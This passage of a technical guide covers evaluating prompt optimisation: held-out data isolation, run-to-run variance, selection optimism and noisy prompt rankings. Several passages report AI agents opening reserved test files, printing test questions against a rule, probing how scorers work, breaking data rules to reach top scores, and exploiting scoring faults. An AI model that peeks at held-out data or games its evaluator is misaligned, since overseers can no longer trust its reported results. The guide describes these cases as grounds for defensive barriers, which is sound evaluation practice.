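Providers can also change a model without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product using *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have graded. The current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. Since the answers and the human grades never change, only a change in the judge can systematically move the gap between its grades and the human ones. In 60 runs where the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the change to the judge every time. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the cases where nothing had changed.

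To check the task model for changes, the company can run the starting prompt on the same 50 feedback tickets at the start of each day of the search. The prompt and tickets are fixed, so a large change in the results suggests that the model or the software around it has changed. Small changes are normal even when every setting is frozen, partly because of how providers batch requests.

### Keeping held-out files away from the agent

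Meiklejohn's *The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026) describes an autonomous research program, built from language models, that had written rules but few working barriers. The program analysed live recordings of the band Goose. Its plan reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for a final test, but it opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing blocked access. In Ursekar and colleagues' *VeRO*, the agent that printed a test question had also received a written rule against looking.

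Meiklejohn removed two abandoned, contaminated projects from the main folder, but 1,120 files of measurements derived from them remained in shared storage. A later project used 131 of these files to calculate a threshold. Removing them barely changed the threshold, so the harm was small in this case.

In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), Meiklejohn concludes that a derived file should have the same restrictions as the data it came from. Some of the 1,120 files came from a faulty way of measuring the music rather than from leaks. But one integrity check had compared a recorded value with one recalculated from a cache, and the two matched because both came from the same contaminated computation. A matching hash likewise proves that a file is unchanged, but not that it is free of test data.

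For the tickets, derived files include the task model's saved answers on validation tickets, lists of errors, and any search index built from all 400 tickets. The near-duplicate check compares every pair of tickets, so its output has to stay with the held-out files too.

The company can divide the work among three accounts:

1. The optimiser's account holds the 150 feedback tickets, the candidate prompts, and the scores and comments from feedback tickets.
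2. The scoring account holds the validation tickets, the scoring code, and every log and cache derived from those tickets. The optimiser can't open any of it.
3. A member of staff keeps the test tickets in a third account until the search is over and the winning prompt is final.

The optimiser reaches the scoring account through a single command, which submits a prompt and returns the candidate's number, one bit and the number of attempts left. Error messages also need a fixed format, such as "Error 3", because a message like "Could not read the answer to 'Our March export stopped at row 5000 again'" reveals a ticket.

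These barriers need strengthening if the optimiser edits a whole harness, because the harness's code has to run on the held-out items and could copy them to a shared folder, possibly through ordinary logging. The scoring account should therefore run each candidate in a temporary environment that can reach only the task model. It should then pass the candidate's answers to the scoring code and delete everything else the candidate wrote.

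The scoring code needs protection even when the agent can't access the labels. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). An optimiser can get the required answer format from a short description, so it doesn't need to open the code. If it runs a copy on the feedback tickets, that copy should be read-only.

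### Two searches with a fixed evaluator

Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, built a research loop around this separation. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had a coding agent search for better ways to combine 23 experts' forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The loop has four files:

- written instructions
- one script that the agent may edit
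- an evaluator that it may not edit
- a log of every attempt

The evaluator runs the script on data up to 2016 and returns one number, the typical size of the forecast errors. It passes the script only data from before each forecast date, so the script can't look ahead. The loop keeps a new script if the number improves and otherwise restores the previous one. The log includes failed attempts, and Shin saved the code for each, so a reader can recompute any score.

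Shin collected the held-out data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the search had ended, so the agent's workspace contained no held-out file during the search. Shin then scored each winning script once. The table compares each script's errors with those of a simple average of the forecasts, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Search | Attempts | Data used in the search | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
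| 1 | 232 | −14.2% | −5.5% |
| 2 | 228 | −49.0% | −18.9% |
| 3 | 201 | −19.2% | +8.9% |

The third search looked better than the first until its method did worse than a simple average on the held-out data. The successes are less certain than the table suggests, because the held-out period has only 36 quarters and includes the pandemic. Neither improvement was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.18 and 0.13). The language model may also have learned about the post-2016 economy in training, and restricting the workspace can't prevent that. This problem is less likely with the company's private tickets.

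The written instructions were less effective than the fixed evaluator. They told the agent to tune one forecasting method and "not try to combine with other methods", but all three searches moved towards broader methods as progress slowed. This was partly because the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent got stuck. The log recorded every step, so Shin could see when each search left the original task.

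Hugging Face's legal search relied on an audit and a frozen split of tasks. The team drew the tasks from a public set of 1,251, fixing the data version and random seed. The search used 24 tasks, one from each area of legal practice. The test set had another 100, which matched the full collection in features such as subject, document length and file type but also included the most extreme cases. A model proposed changes to the harness, and ordinary code ran and scored them and decided which to keep.

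The instructions banned the agent from reading the test tasks, and code rejected any round in which it did. This is stronger than a written ban alone but weaker than giving the agent no test file to open, because rejecting a round discards the candidate but may leave a copied test task in the agent's notes. The final harness raised the share of criteria met from 63.1% to 83.3% on the search tasks and from 63.4% to 80.1% on the test tasks, so most of the gain carried over.

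### How skill-creator uses its held-out requests

A widely available tool from Anthropic hides held-out results from the model that does the rewriting, but then uses those results to pick the winner. A *skill* is a folder of instructions that Anthropic's model Claude can load for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Claude decides whether to load it by reading a short description. Anthropic's *skill-creator* includes a loop that tunes this description:

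1. A supervising agent writes 20 sample requests, about half of which should trigger the skill, and the user reviews them.
2. Code shuffles each half and puts 60% of the requests in a training set and 40% in what Anthropic calls a test set. With ten requests of each kind, this gives 12 and eight.
3. The code runs each request three times with the current description. A request that should trigger the skill passes if it does so at least twice, and one that shouldn't passes if it does so at most once.
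4. The code removes the test results from the history and sends the rest to a separate Claude session, which writes a new description.
5. The loop stops when every training request passes or after five descriptions, including the original. It then returns the description that passed the most test requests, with ties going to the earliest.

Step 4 protects the rewriting from evaluation leakage, although the code doesn't limit which files the rewriting session can open. Step 5 uses the eight requests to pick the winner, which makes them a validation set whatever they are called, and biases the winner's returned score upward. If each of the five descriptions had a true pass rate of 75% and their errors were independent, the best score would average 7.3 out of eight, or 91%.

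The supervising agent also sees the held-out requests. It wrote them, and Anthropic tells it to regularly check the loop's output, which lists the start of each test request and whether it passed. This does no harm within a single run, because another session writes the descriptions. But if the agent edits the winning description by hand, or revises the skill and starts again, the test requests can influence the result.

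The code always uses the same random seed, so rerunning it on the same file reuses the same eight test requests. But if someone adds a request to the file, the shuffle changes, and requests that the rewriting model studied in the first run can end up in the test set. A saved list of assignments, like the one in the ticket manifest, would prevent this.

A user needs another test set to measure the improvement fairly. Someone who has not seen the loop's results could write 20 new requests and run the original and winning descriptions on them once. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports better triggering on five of six public skills, but not how many requests were used or whether they were new.

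### When to replace a frozen set

A frozen evaluation set slowly stops resembling incoming tickets, for example because the company launches a product or changes its refund policy. Scores on the set remain comparable with one another, but they measure performance on older tickets.

Accuracy on 50 new tickets won't reliably reveal this, since a drop of less than about 13 points could be due to chance. Staff can notice the change sooner by reading the new tickets and counting those on topics the frozen sets don't cover.

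The company should write the replacement rule into the manifest before the search, so that nobody can discard a set because its result was disappointing. It could replace the validation and test sets every six months, or earlier if a category's definition changes or more than a tenth of new tickets concern a subject the sets don't cover. Using up the query budget is also a reason to replace the validation set. The company should also check whether it still needs the tuned prompt. Anthropic recommends a similar check for skills, because a newer model may do the task just as well without the skill.

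When a new test set replaces the old one, staff can run both the starting prompt and the prompt in use on each set to make the old and new scores comparable. Suppose the prompt in use scores 86% on the old set and 80% on the new one. If the starting prompt drops from 80% to 74%, the new tickets are probably harder, and the prompt in use is still 6 points better than the starting prompt. If the starting prompt stays at 80%, the gain has probably disappeared, and the company has reason to start a new search.

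## Measuring how much scores vary between identical runs

Suppose the company runs its starting prompt on the 50 validation tickets and gets 36 right, a score of 72%. An hour later it runs the same prompt on the same tickets and gets 33 right, or 66%. Every hash still matches the manifest. If the next candidate scores 74%, the company can't tell whether the new wording helped or the candidate scored higher by chance. To judge that, it needs to estimate the response variance.

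### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. With the temperature setting at 1, the model uses these probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. If it gives "billing" a probability of 55% and "login trouble" 45%, at temperature 1 it will file the same ticket under login trouble in nearly half of all runs.

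Outputs often differ between identical runs at temperature 0, even though nothing is drawn at random. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

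Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result, so something must be changing the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the change to how many other requests the server is handling. A server processes requests in batches, and its *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics chip, split up their sums differently for large and small batches. A ticket sent at a busy moment can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic from the same ticket sent at a quiet one. Standard kernels are generally not *batch-invariant*, which means the result for one request can depend on the size of its batch.

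Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this on the open model Qwen3-235B. At temperature 0, it asked the model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

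A category name is only a few tokens long, so a ticket classifier at temperature 0 should change its answer only when two categories are nearly tied. A model that reasons at length before answering has many more chances to diverge. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, presented at NeurIPS, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The table shows how much accuracy varied across the set-ups for two of the models.

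| Model and test | Standard deviation, 16-bit numbers (BF16) | Standard deviation, 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Reasoning model, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary model, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Ordinary model, MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0 |

The 9-point figure looks alarming, but AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so it amounts to fewer than three of them.

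Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable on one set-up, and 32-bit arithmetic makes them nearly repeatable across several. People who run the model themselves can use either, but a company that rents a model from a provider usually can't, so it has to measure the variation.

### Fixed seeds and stored answers

Fixing the random seed makes the model's draws repeatable, as long as the arithmetic stays the same, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. The seed selects one sequence of draws, so a prompt that scores well by luck with that sequence will do so every time. Using the same seed for two prompts doesn't give them equal luck either, because different wording changes the probabilities, and the same draws then lead to different answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes fixed seeds and low temperatures as brittle because they work only for exactly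 the same model.

Cached responses hide the variation between runs. DSPy caches model calls in memory and on disk, so someone who scores a prompt five times may get the first result five times and conclude that the response variance is zero. In DSPy, a new `rollout_id` forces a fresh response only if the temperature is above 0. At temperature 0, users can switch off the caches. Other software may also cache responses. CoreWeave's *Response caching* describes an optional service that returns a stored response byte for byte, even when the request sets a non-zero temperature.

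### Tools, environments and judges

When the task model is an agent, each step depends on the one before, so small differences between runs grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each pairing at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the combination. If each agent is run only once, an improvement of two or three points could easily be luck.

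Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the agents' scores more consistent. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended settings, although ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 made things worse. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a Django issue, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

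The agent's environment also adds variation. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources and found a 6-point difference in scores between the largest and the smallest. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, agents solved tasks they could not solve before. Time limits can also change a result. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) submitted programs to the coding site LeetCode, where 7.3% of the runs failed for taking too long. The site's timing can differ between two submissions of identical code.

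Whole searches vary as well. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of coding agent and model, running each 52 times. In each run, the agent had up to 40 experiments to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Retraining a finished program moved its score by only about 0.0002, so the scoring can't explain the variation between runs. The company should therefore expect two optimisation runs with identical settings to return prompts of different quality.

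An unusually high score may also come from breaking the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 searches did this, including the seven with the highest scores.

A judge can also grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent, but some still changed. The 13.6% probably overstates the randomness in ordinary grading, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order. Because of the shuffling, some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

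Averaging over many answers reduces the judge's noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of German public-sector tasks, had a judge grade 200 answers per task ten times. The confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but neighbouring models in the ranking often differed by no more than that.

A team can measure how much of the variation comes from the judge by grading saved answers again, without rerunning the task model. When the agent runs again too, its own inconsistency may matter more. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The overall score was the average of five judge grades and the pass rate on automatic checks. The pass rate was only one of the six parts but accounted for 60.5% of the score's variance. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on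 the other 16.

Repeated grading can't correct a judge that is always too harsh, because more repeats only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that judges were very consistent in scoring essays, but each was wrong in its own direction.

### The variance of an average score

The manifest sets the temperature to 0, so a ticket classifier's short answers would probably vary little between runs. Suppose the company instead uses the model's default temperature, both in the search and after launch. With the starting prompt, the model has a 90% chance of getting each ticket right in one half of the tickets and a 50% chance in the other half, so its average accuracy is 70%.

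Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the variance of an average score over n items with m runs each:

variance = (item variance + response variance / m) / n

The item variance is the variance of the tickets' success rates. Each rate here is 20 percentage points from the average, so the item variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The response variance of a ticket with success rate p is p(1 − p), and its average over the tickets is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17. The standard error is the square root of the result.

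| Tickets | Runs of each | Rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 2.0 |

For a total of 200 rollouts, running 200 tickets once each is better than running 50 tickets four times each, because repeats reduce only the variance between runs of the same ticket, while extra tickets also reduce the variance that comes from differences between tickets. As with the earlier error limits, the true errors will be larger if one customer's tickets tend to succeed or fail together.

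Treating four runs on each of 50 tickets as 200 separate results understates the standard error, giving 3.2 points instead of 4.1. In Zhou and colleagues' data from 16 models run five times on each of 99 LeetCode problems, this mistake typically halved the width of the confidence intervals.

In the ticket example, unlimited repeats would cut the standard error of a single run by 56%, from 6.5 points to 2.8. Zhou and colleagues found that repeats could cut it by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one. On about 80% of the problems, their models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little response variance to average away. Real tickets may be more like those problems than like the invented example, since many clearly belong in one category.

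Repeats can help more than the table suggests when a search compares two prompts on the same tickets. Much of the item variance cancels out, because a hard ticket is usually hard for both prompts. The same happened when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, which is why Wang's finding that response variance usually exceeds item variance seems to contradict the table.

Repeating runs on the same tickets still can't replace testing on new ones. Wang gives the example of two models that always give the same answers and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeated runs would show no variation, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

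If new tickets need labels, the choice also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of runs per item that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

m = √( (response variance / item variance) × (cost of a labelled item / cost of a rollout) )

If labelling a ticket costs as much as 20 rollouts, the best number of runs per ticket with the variances above is √(4.25 × 20), or about nine. With the median ratio from the LeetCode problems, 0.34, it would be about three.

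Lowering the temperature doesn't replace repeated runs. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model gets all of the easier half of the tickets right on every run, and the same 50% of the harder half. The response variance falls to zero, but the item variance rises from 0.04 to 0.19. The standard error on 50 tickets is then 6.1 points, only slightly below the 6.5 for one run at the default temperature, and further runs can't reduce it. Accuracy also rises from 70% to 75%.

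Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Changing the temperature can also change accuracy substantially. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The company should measure its classifier at the temperature it will use after launch.

### How many runs a comparison needs

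Bjarnason and colleagues also show how to calculate the number of runs needed to detect an improvement. Suppose two prompts are each run n times on the same items, and the scores of identical runs have standard deviation s. Each prompt's average score has standard error s/√n, so the difference between the two averages has standard error s√(2/n).

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that mark, the true difference D has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So D = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives:

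n = 2(s/D)²(1.96 + 0.84)²

The median s across their 12 combinations was 1.5 points. At that value, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (1.5/2)² × 7.84 ≈ 8.8 runs of each agent, which rounds up to nine. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each.

The formula gives too few runs for large differences. It gives only two runs for detecting a 5-point difference, but it assumes that the team already knows s, and two runs give a very poor estimate of it. It also leaves out item variance, because s comes from repeated runs on the same tasks. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500.

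For the 50 validation tickets, s is √(0.17/50), or 5.8 points. If both prompts vary this much, detecting a 5-point difference takes 22 runs of each, or 1,100 rollouts per prompt. Detecting a 10-point difference takes six runs of each. With 200 tickets, s falls to 2.9 points and six runs are enough to detect a 5-point difference, but they still take 1,200 rollouts per prompt. The totals are similar because this kind of noise depends only on the number of rollouts. The larger set is still better because it gives a better estimate of how the prompts will do on new tickets.

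### Why prompt tuning works on some tasks and stalls on others

A search can make progress only if the differences between candidates stand out from the noise. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variance of candidates' scores into a part from the responses and a part from the prompts. For c candidates, each tested m times on the same n items:

expected variance of the scores = (1 − 1/c) × response variance / (n × m) + variance of the candidates' true accuracies

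Every candidate faces the same items, so item variance doesn't appear. Suppose 16 ticket prompts each run once on 50 tickets. The response part of the variance, which is noise, is 15/16 × 0.17/50 = 0.0032. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the prompt part is 0.03² = 0.0009, so noise accounts for 78% of the variance in the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, noise accounts for only 24%, and the search can pick out good prompts much more easily.

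Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better prompts for two tasks. Scores on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose both in training and on new questions, while scores on AIME stayed flat. GEPA also improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

To find out why, they generated 16 prompts and collected 128 answers to every question with each prompt. On IFBench, scores varied more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt, while the opposite was true on AIME. This is probably because a prompt can easily get a model to check a word limit but can't do much to improve its mathematics. When they tuned prompts for one AIME question at a time, training scores rose most on the questions where scores varied most between prompts.

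Adding questions averages out the response noise, but it can also shrink the differences between prompts. On AIME, a prompt that helped with one question often hurt on another, so the prompts' averages moved closer together over many questions. On IFBench, good prompts tended to help on all kinds of questions, and the ratio of prompt variance to response variance stayed steady as the question set grew.

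The method that gives *p1* its name therefore trains on only the few questions where scores differ most between prompts, two by default. Two AIME questions were enough to produce a prompt that also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks. The company shouldn't copy this, because two tickets can't cover all its categories. Finding the questions where scores differ most also requires generating many answers, 61,440 (16 × 30 × 128) for the AIME analysis alone.

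The split is more useful as a warning. If several very different ticket prompts score no further apart than repeated runs of one prompt, the search will mostly pick prompts whose runs happened to score well.

### Scoring the starting prompt before tuning it

Before any tuning, the company should score the unchanged starting prompt several times. It can use the 50 feedback tickets that it has set aside for daily checks on the task model, which saves the validation tickets for comparing candidates. Five runs take 250 rollouts:

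1. Switch off every cache of model responses.
2. Run the starting prompt on the 50 tickets five times, at different hours, because the load on the provider's servers can affect the answers.
3. For each ticket, take the share of correct answers, p, and calculate 5/4 × p(1 − p). The average over the 50 tickets is the response variance. The factor 5/4 is needed because p is itself an estimate from only five runs.
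4. Calculate the variance of the 50 values of p and subtract one fifth of the response variance. The result is the item variance.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Correct answers out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | 16 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The average accuracy is 70%, the response variance is 0.166 and the item variance is 0.046. The standard deviation between runs is √(0.166/50), or 5.8 points. The company could instead take the standard deviation of the five overall scores, but that uses less of the data than the ticket-by-ticket calculation, and with so few scores the estimate could easily be off by a third. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, even two or three runs gave a reasonable estimate of how the variance divides between responses and items.

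Given these figures, a candidate that beats the starting prompt by 4 points in a single run may be no better. In the daily check, a score within about 12 points of the five-run average is no reason to suspect that the provider has changed the model.

If the response variance is close to zero, one run per ticket is enough, and the company should spend its money on labelling more tickets. If it is large, staff should read the 33 tickets with mixed results before starting the search. If a ticket is classified as billing in some runs and login trouble in others, the starting prompt may lack a rule for telling the two apart, which a person can add in one sentence.

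## Choosing between prompts when scores are noisy

Picking the highest score produces selection optimism even if no candidate is better than the starting prompt. Suppose the company runs 20 prompts once each on the 50 validation tickets, and on each ticket every prompt has the same chance of being right as the starting prompt. The scores then differ only because of response variance. With the response variance of 0.17 from the earlier example, each score has a standard error of 5.8 points.

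On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore appear about 11 points better than the starting prompt (1.87 × 5.8), although it is no better. This false gain would be about 7 points with five candidates and about 15 with 100. Running each of the 20 prompts four times per ticket halves the standard error and cuts the false gain to 5.4 points, but takes 4,000 rollouts instead of 1,000.

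Repeated runs can't correct for a prompt that happens to suit these particular tickets. Suppose the 20 prompts are still equally accurate over all future tickets, but each helps with some and hurts with others, so that the success rate on any one ticket varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. By chance, some prompts will do better on the 50 validation tickets than on future ones, and the search will tend to pick one of them.

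| Runs per ticket | Total false gain | From lucky outputs | From fit to the 50 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 points | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

More runs reduce the total but increase the part that comes from fit, because more precise scores make it easier to find the prompt that happens to suit these tickets. Reducing that part takes more tickets.

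### Checking a gain against luck

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* estimates how large a gain luck alone would produce in a given search. The method subtracts the starting prompt's score from the winner's score on each validation item and shifts these differences so that they average zero. It then resamples them with random signs to simulate a candidate that is no better than the starting prompt. It creates as many simulated candidates as the search tested, keeps the best, and repeats this 20,000 times.

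The table shows results for GEPA and for SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a skill file, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model. Scoring differed between searches, so figures are best compared within a row.

| Search | Items | Candidates | Validation gain | Typical gain from luck | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
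| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |

The GEPA and SkillOpt searches on MATH-500 both gained 6.0 points on validation. Most of the gain carried over to the test for GEPA, which had compared three candidates on 100 items, but almost none did for SkillOpt, which had compared 20 candidates on 50 items.

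A gain can exceed these limits and still not carry over to the test set. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, more than luck is likely to produce in any of the four searches above, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. The simulation can therefore help dismiss small gains, but it can't confirm large ones.

### How often the top prompt changes

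Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a prompt ranking depends on the choice of items. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). They used three small models to rank the prompts on random subsets of the items, with five subsets of each size. The models always chose the most likely token, so changes in the rankings came mainly from the choice of items.

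The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the prompts rank in the same order on two subsets, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Items per subset | Rank correlation between subsets | Share of subsets on which the most frequent winner came first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 43% |

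Larger subsets made the overall ranking more stable but hardly helped identify the best prompt. Du and colleagues explain that weak prompts are easy to spot, but strong ones score so similarly that a few items can reorder them. This instability is less harmful than it looks, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal prompts barely affects performance. The harm comes from reporting the winner's higher score as evidence of a real lead.

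One proposed rule is to choose the prompt with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is its average score minus a multiple of its standard error. On held-out subsets, this rule did better than choosing the highest average in six of 18 comparisons, worse in four and the same in eight, which is weak support for it. The rule makes more sense when some candidates have had many more rollouts than others, because it then penalises high scores based on little data.

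### Whether searches lack good prompts or fail to recognise them

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that noisy scores, rather than a lack of good proposals, hold these searches back. They define *resolution* as the smallest true improvement that an evaluation can reliably distinguish from noise. If most available improvements are smaller than that, the search accepts and rejects candidates almost at random. They ran 1,030 complete searches with seven optimisers, including GEPA, and tested the argument in three steps on Terminal-Bench.

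They first checked whether good candidates exist. A model wrote 100 skills after studying 10 tasks, and an agent then used each skill 16 times on each of 10 other tasks. With the best skill, the agent solved 57.5% of attempts, against an average of 49.2% across all skills. This 8.3-point gap is weak evidence that the skill is better, because it comes from picking the best of 100. With 160 attempts per skill and a response variance between 0.1 and 0.2, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills would score about 6 to 9 points above the average.

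Their comparison with a simulation is more convincing. They estimated the success rate of the best skill for each task, then did the same for simulated pools of 100 equally good skills. The estimate was 3.4 points higher for the real skills. This suggests that some skills were better than others, but even a perfect choice for every task would have gained only a few points.

The second step tested whether selection rules could find the better skills. Zeng and colleagues took another 100 skills on 11 tasks, gave each rule the results of one or two runs per skill, and used the remaining runs to measure true quality. Choosing by a single result picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The rules from GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a simpler version of SkillOpt, did so 48.6% of the time. Language-model judges that read the full record of a run did no better, at 45% to 49%.

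This was a very hard test because each choice was based on one or two pass-or-fail results from a single task. If one skill succeeds 55% of the time and another 45%, running each once and breaking ties at random would pick the better one only 55% of the time. With the company's 50 tickets, and counting only response variance, one run per ticket would identify the better of two prompts 5 points apart 73% of the time, and four runs per ticket would do so 89% of the time.

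In the third step, they reran every prompt or skill from 32 searches eight times on the 18 validation tasks that the searches had used. The searches had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the optimiser and model, but in the reruns the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Because the tasks were the same, poor fit to new tasks can't explain the difference. The recorded gains came almost entirely from lucky outputs. A search with 50 tickets should be less affected than one with 18 tasks, but it has the same problem.

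A further experiment tested the remedy by having SkillOpt-Lite average 16 validation runs for each candidate. The mean test score of its final skills rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. This supports the hypothesis more directly than the pairwise choices do, although the improvement is modest for 16 times as many validation runs. Lumer and colleagues saw no held-out benefit from scoring each output three times, but repeated scoring averages out only the judge's noise, not the agent's inconsistency.

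### Large gains and small margins

If noise hides small improvements, searches should succeed mainly when a single change helps with most items. Zeng and colleagues looked for such changes behind large reported gains on 12 benchmarks. For each gain, they picked the instruction in the tuned prompt that seemed most responsible and added only that sentence to the starting prompt. Across 27 model-benchmark combinations, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

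Many of these sentences exploited a fault in the scoring. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, one scorer treated every formula as an empty cell, so telling the model to write plain values raised scores by 26 to 40 points. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the scoring on the affected benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Some large gains were real. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, two harness optimisers raised success by 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The starting agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run gained 29 points by changing only this setting. Good proposals therefore matter as well as good measurement. If the ticket score jumps by 15 points, someone should find the sentence responsible and check whether it fixes a real fault or exploits the scorer.

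The same noise makes it hard to compare optimisers. In the main results of nine papers, Zeng and colleagues found that the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results came with an estimate of variance. They then calculated how many complete optimisation runs each of two methods needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, if each final prompt is scored once:

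| Benchmark | 1.2-point difference | 3.4-point difference | 6.6-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 runs | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

The calculation has the same form as Bjarnason and colleagues' formula, but the variance also includes differences in quality between prompts from separate searches. Scoring each final prompt many times removes most of the evaluation noise. Detecting a 3.4-point difference then takes three searches instead of 23 on Terminal-Bench, but still takes nine instead of 19 on ALFWorld, where separate searches produce prompts of very different quality. A company that has run each of two optimisers only once has little basis for preferring either.

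### Rules for accepting a new prompt

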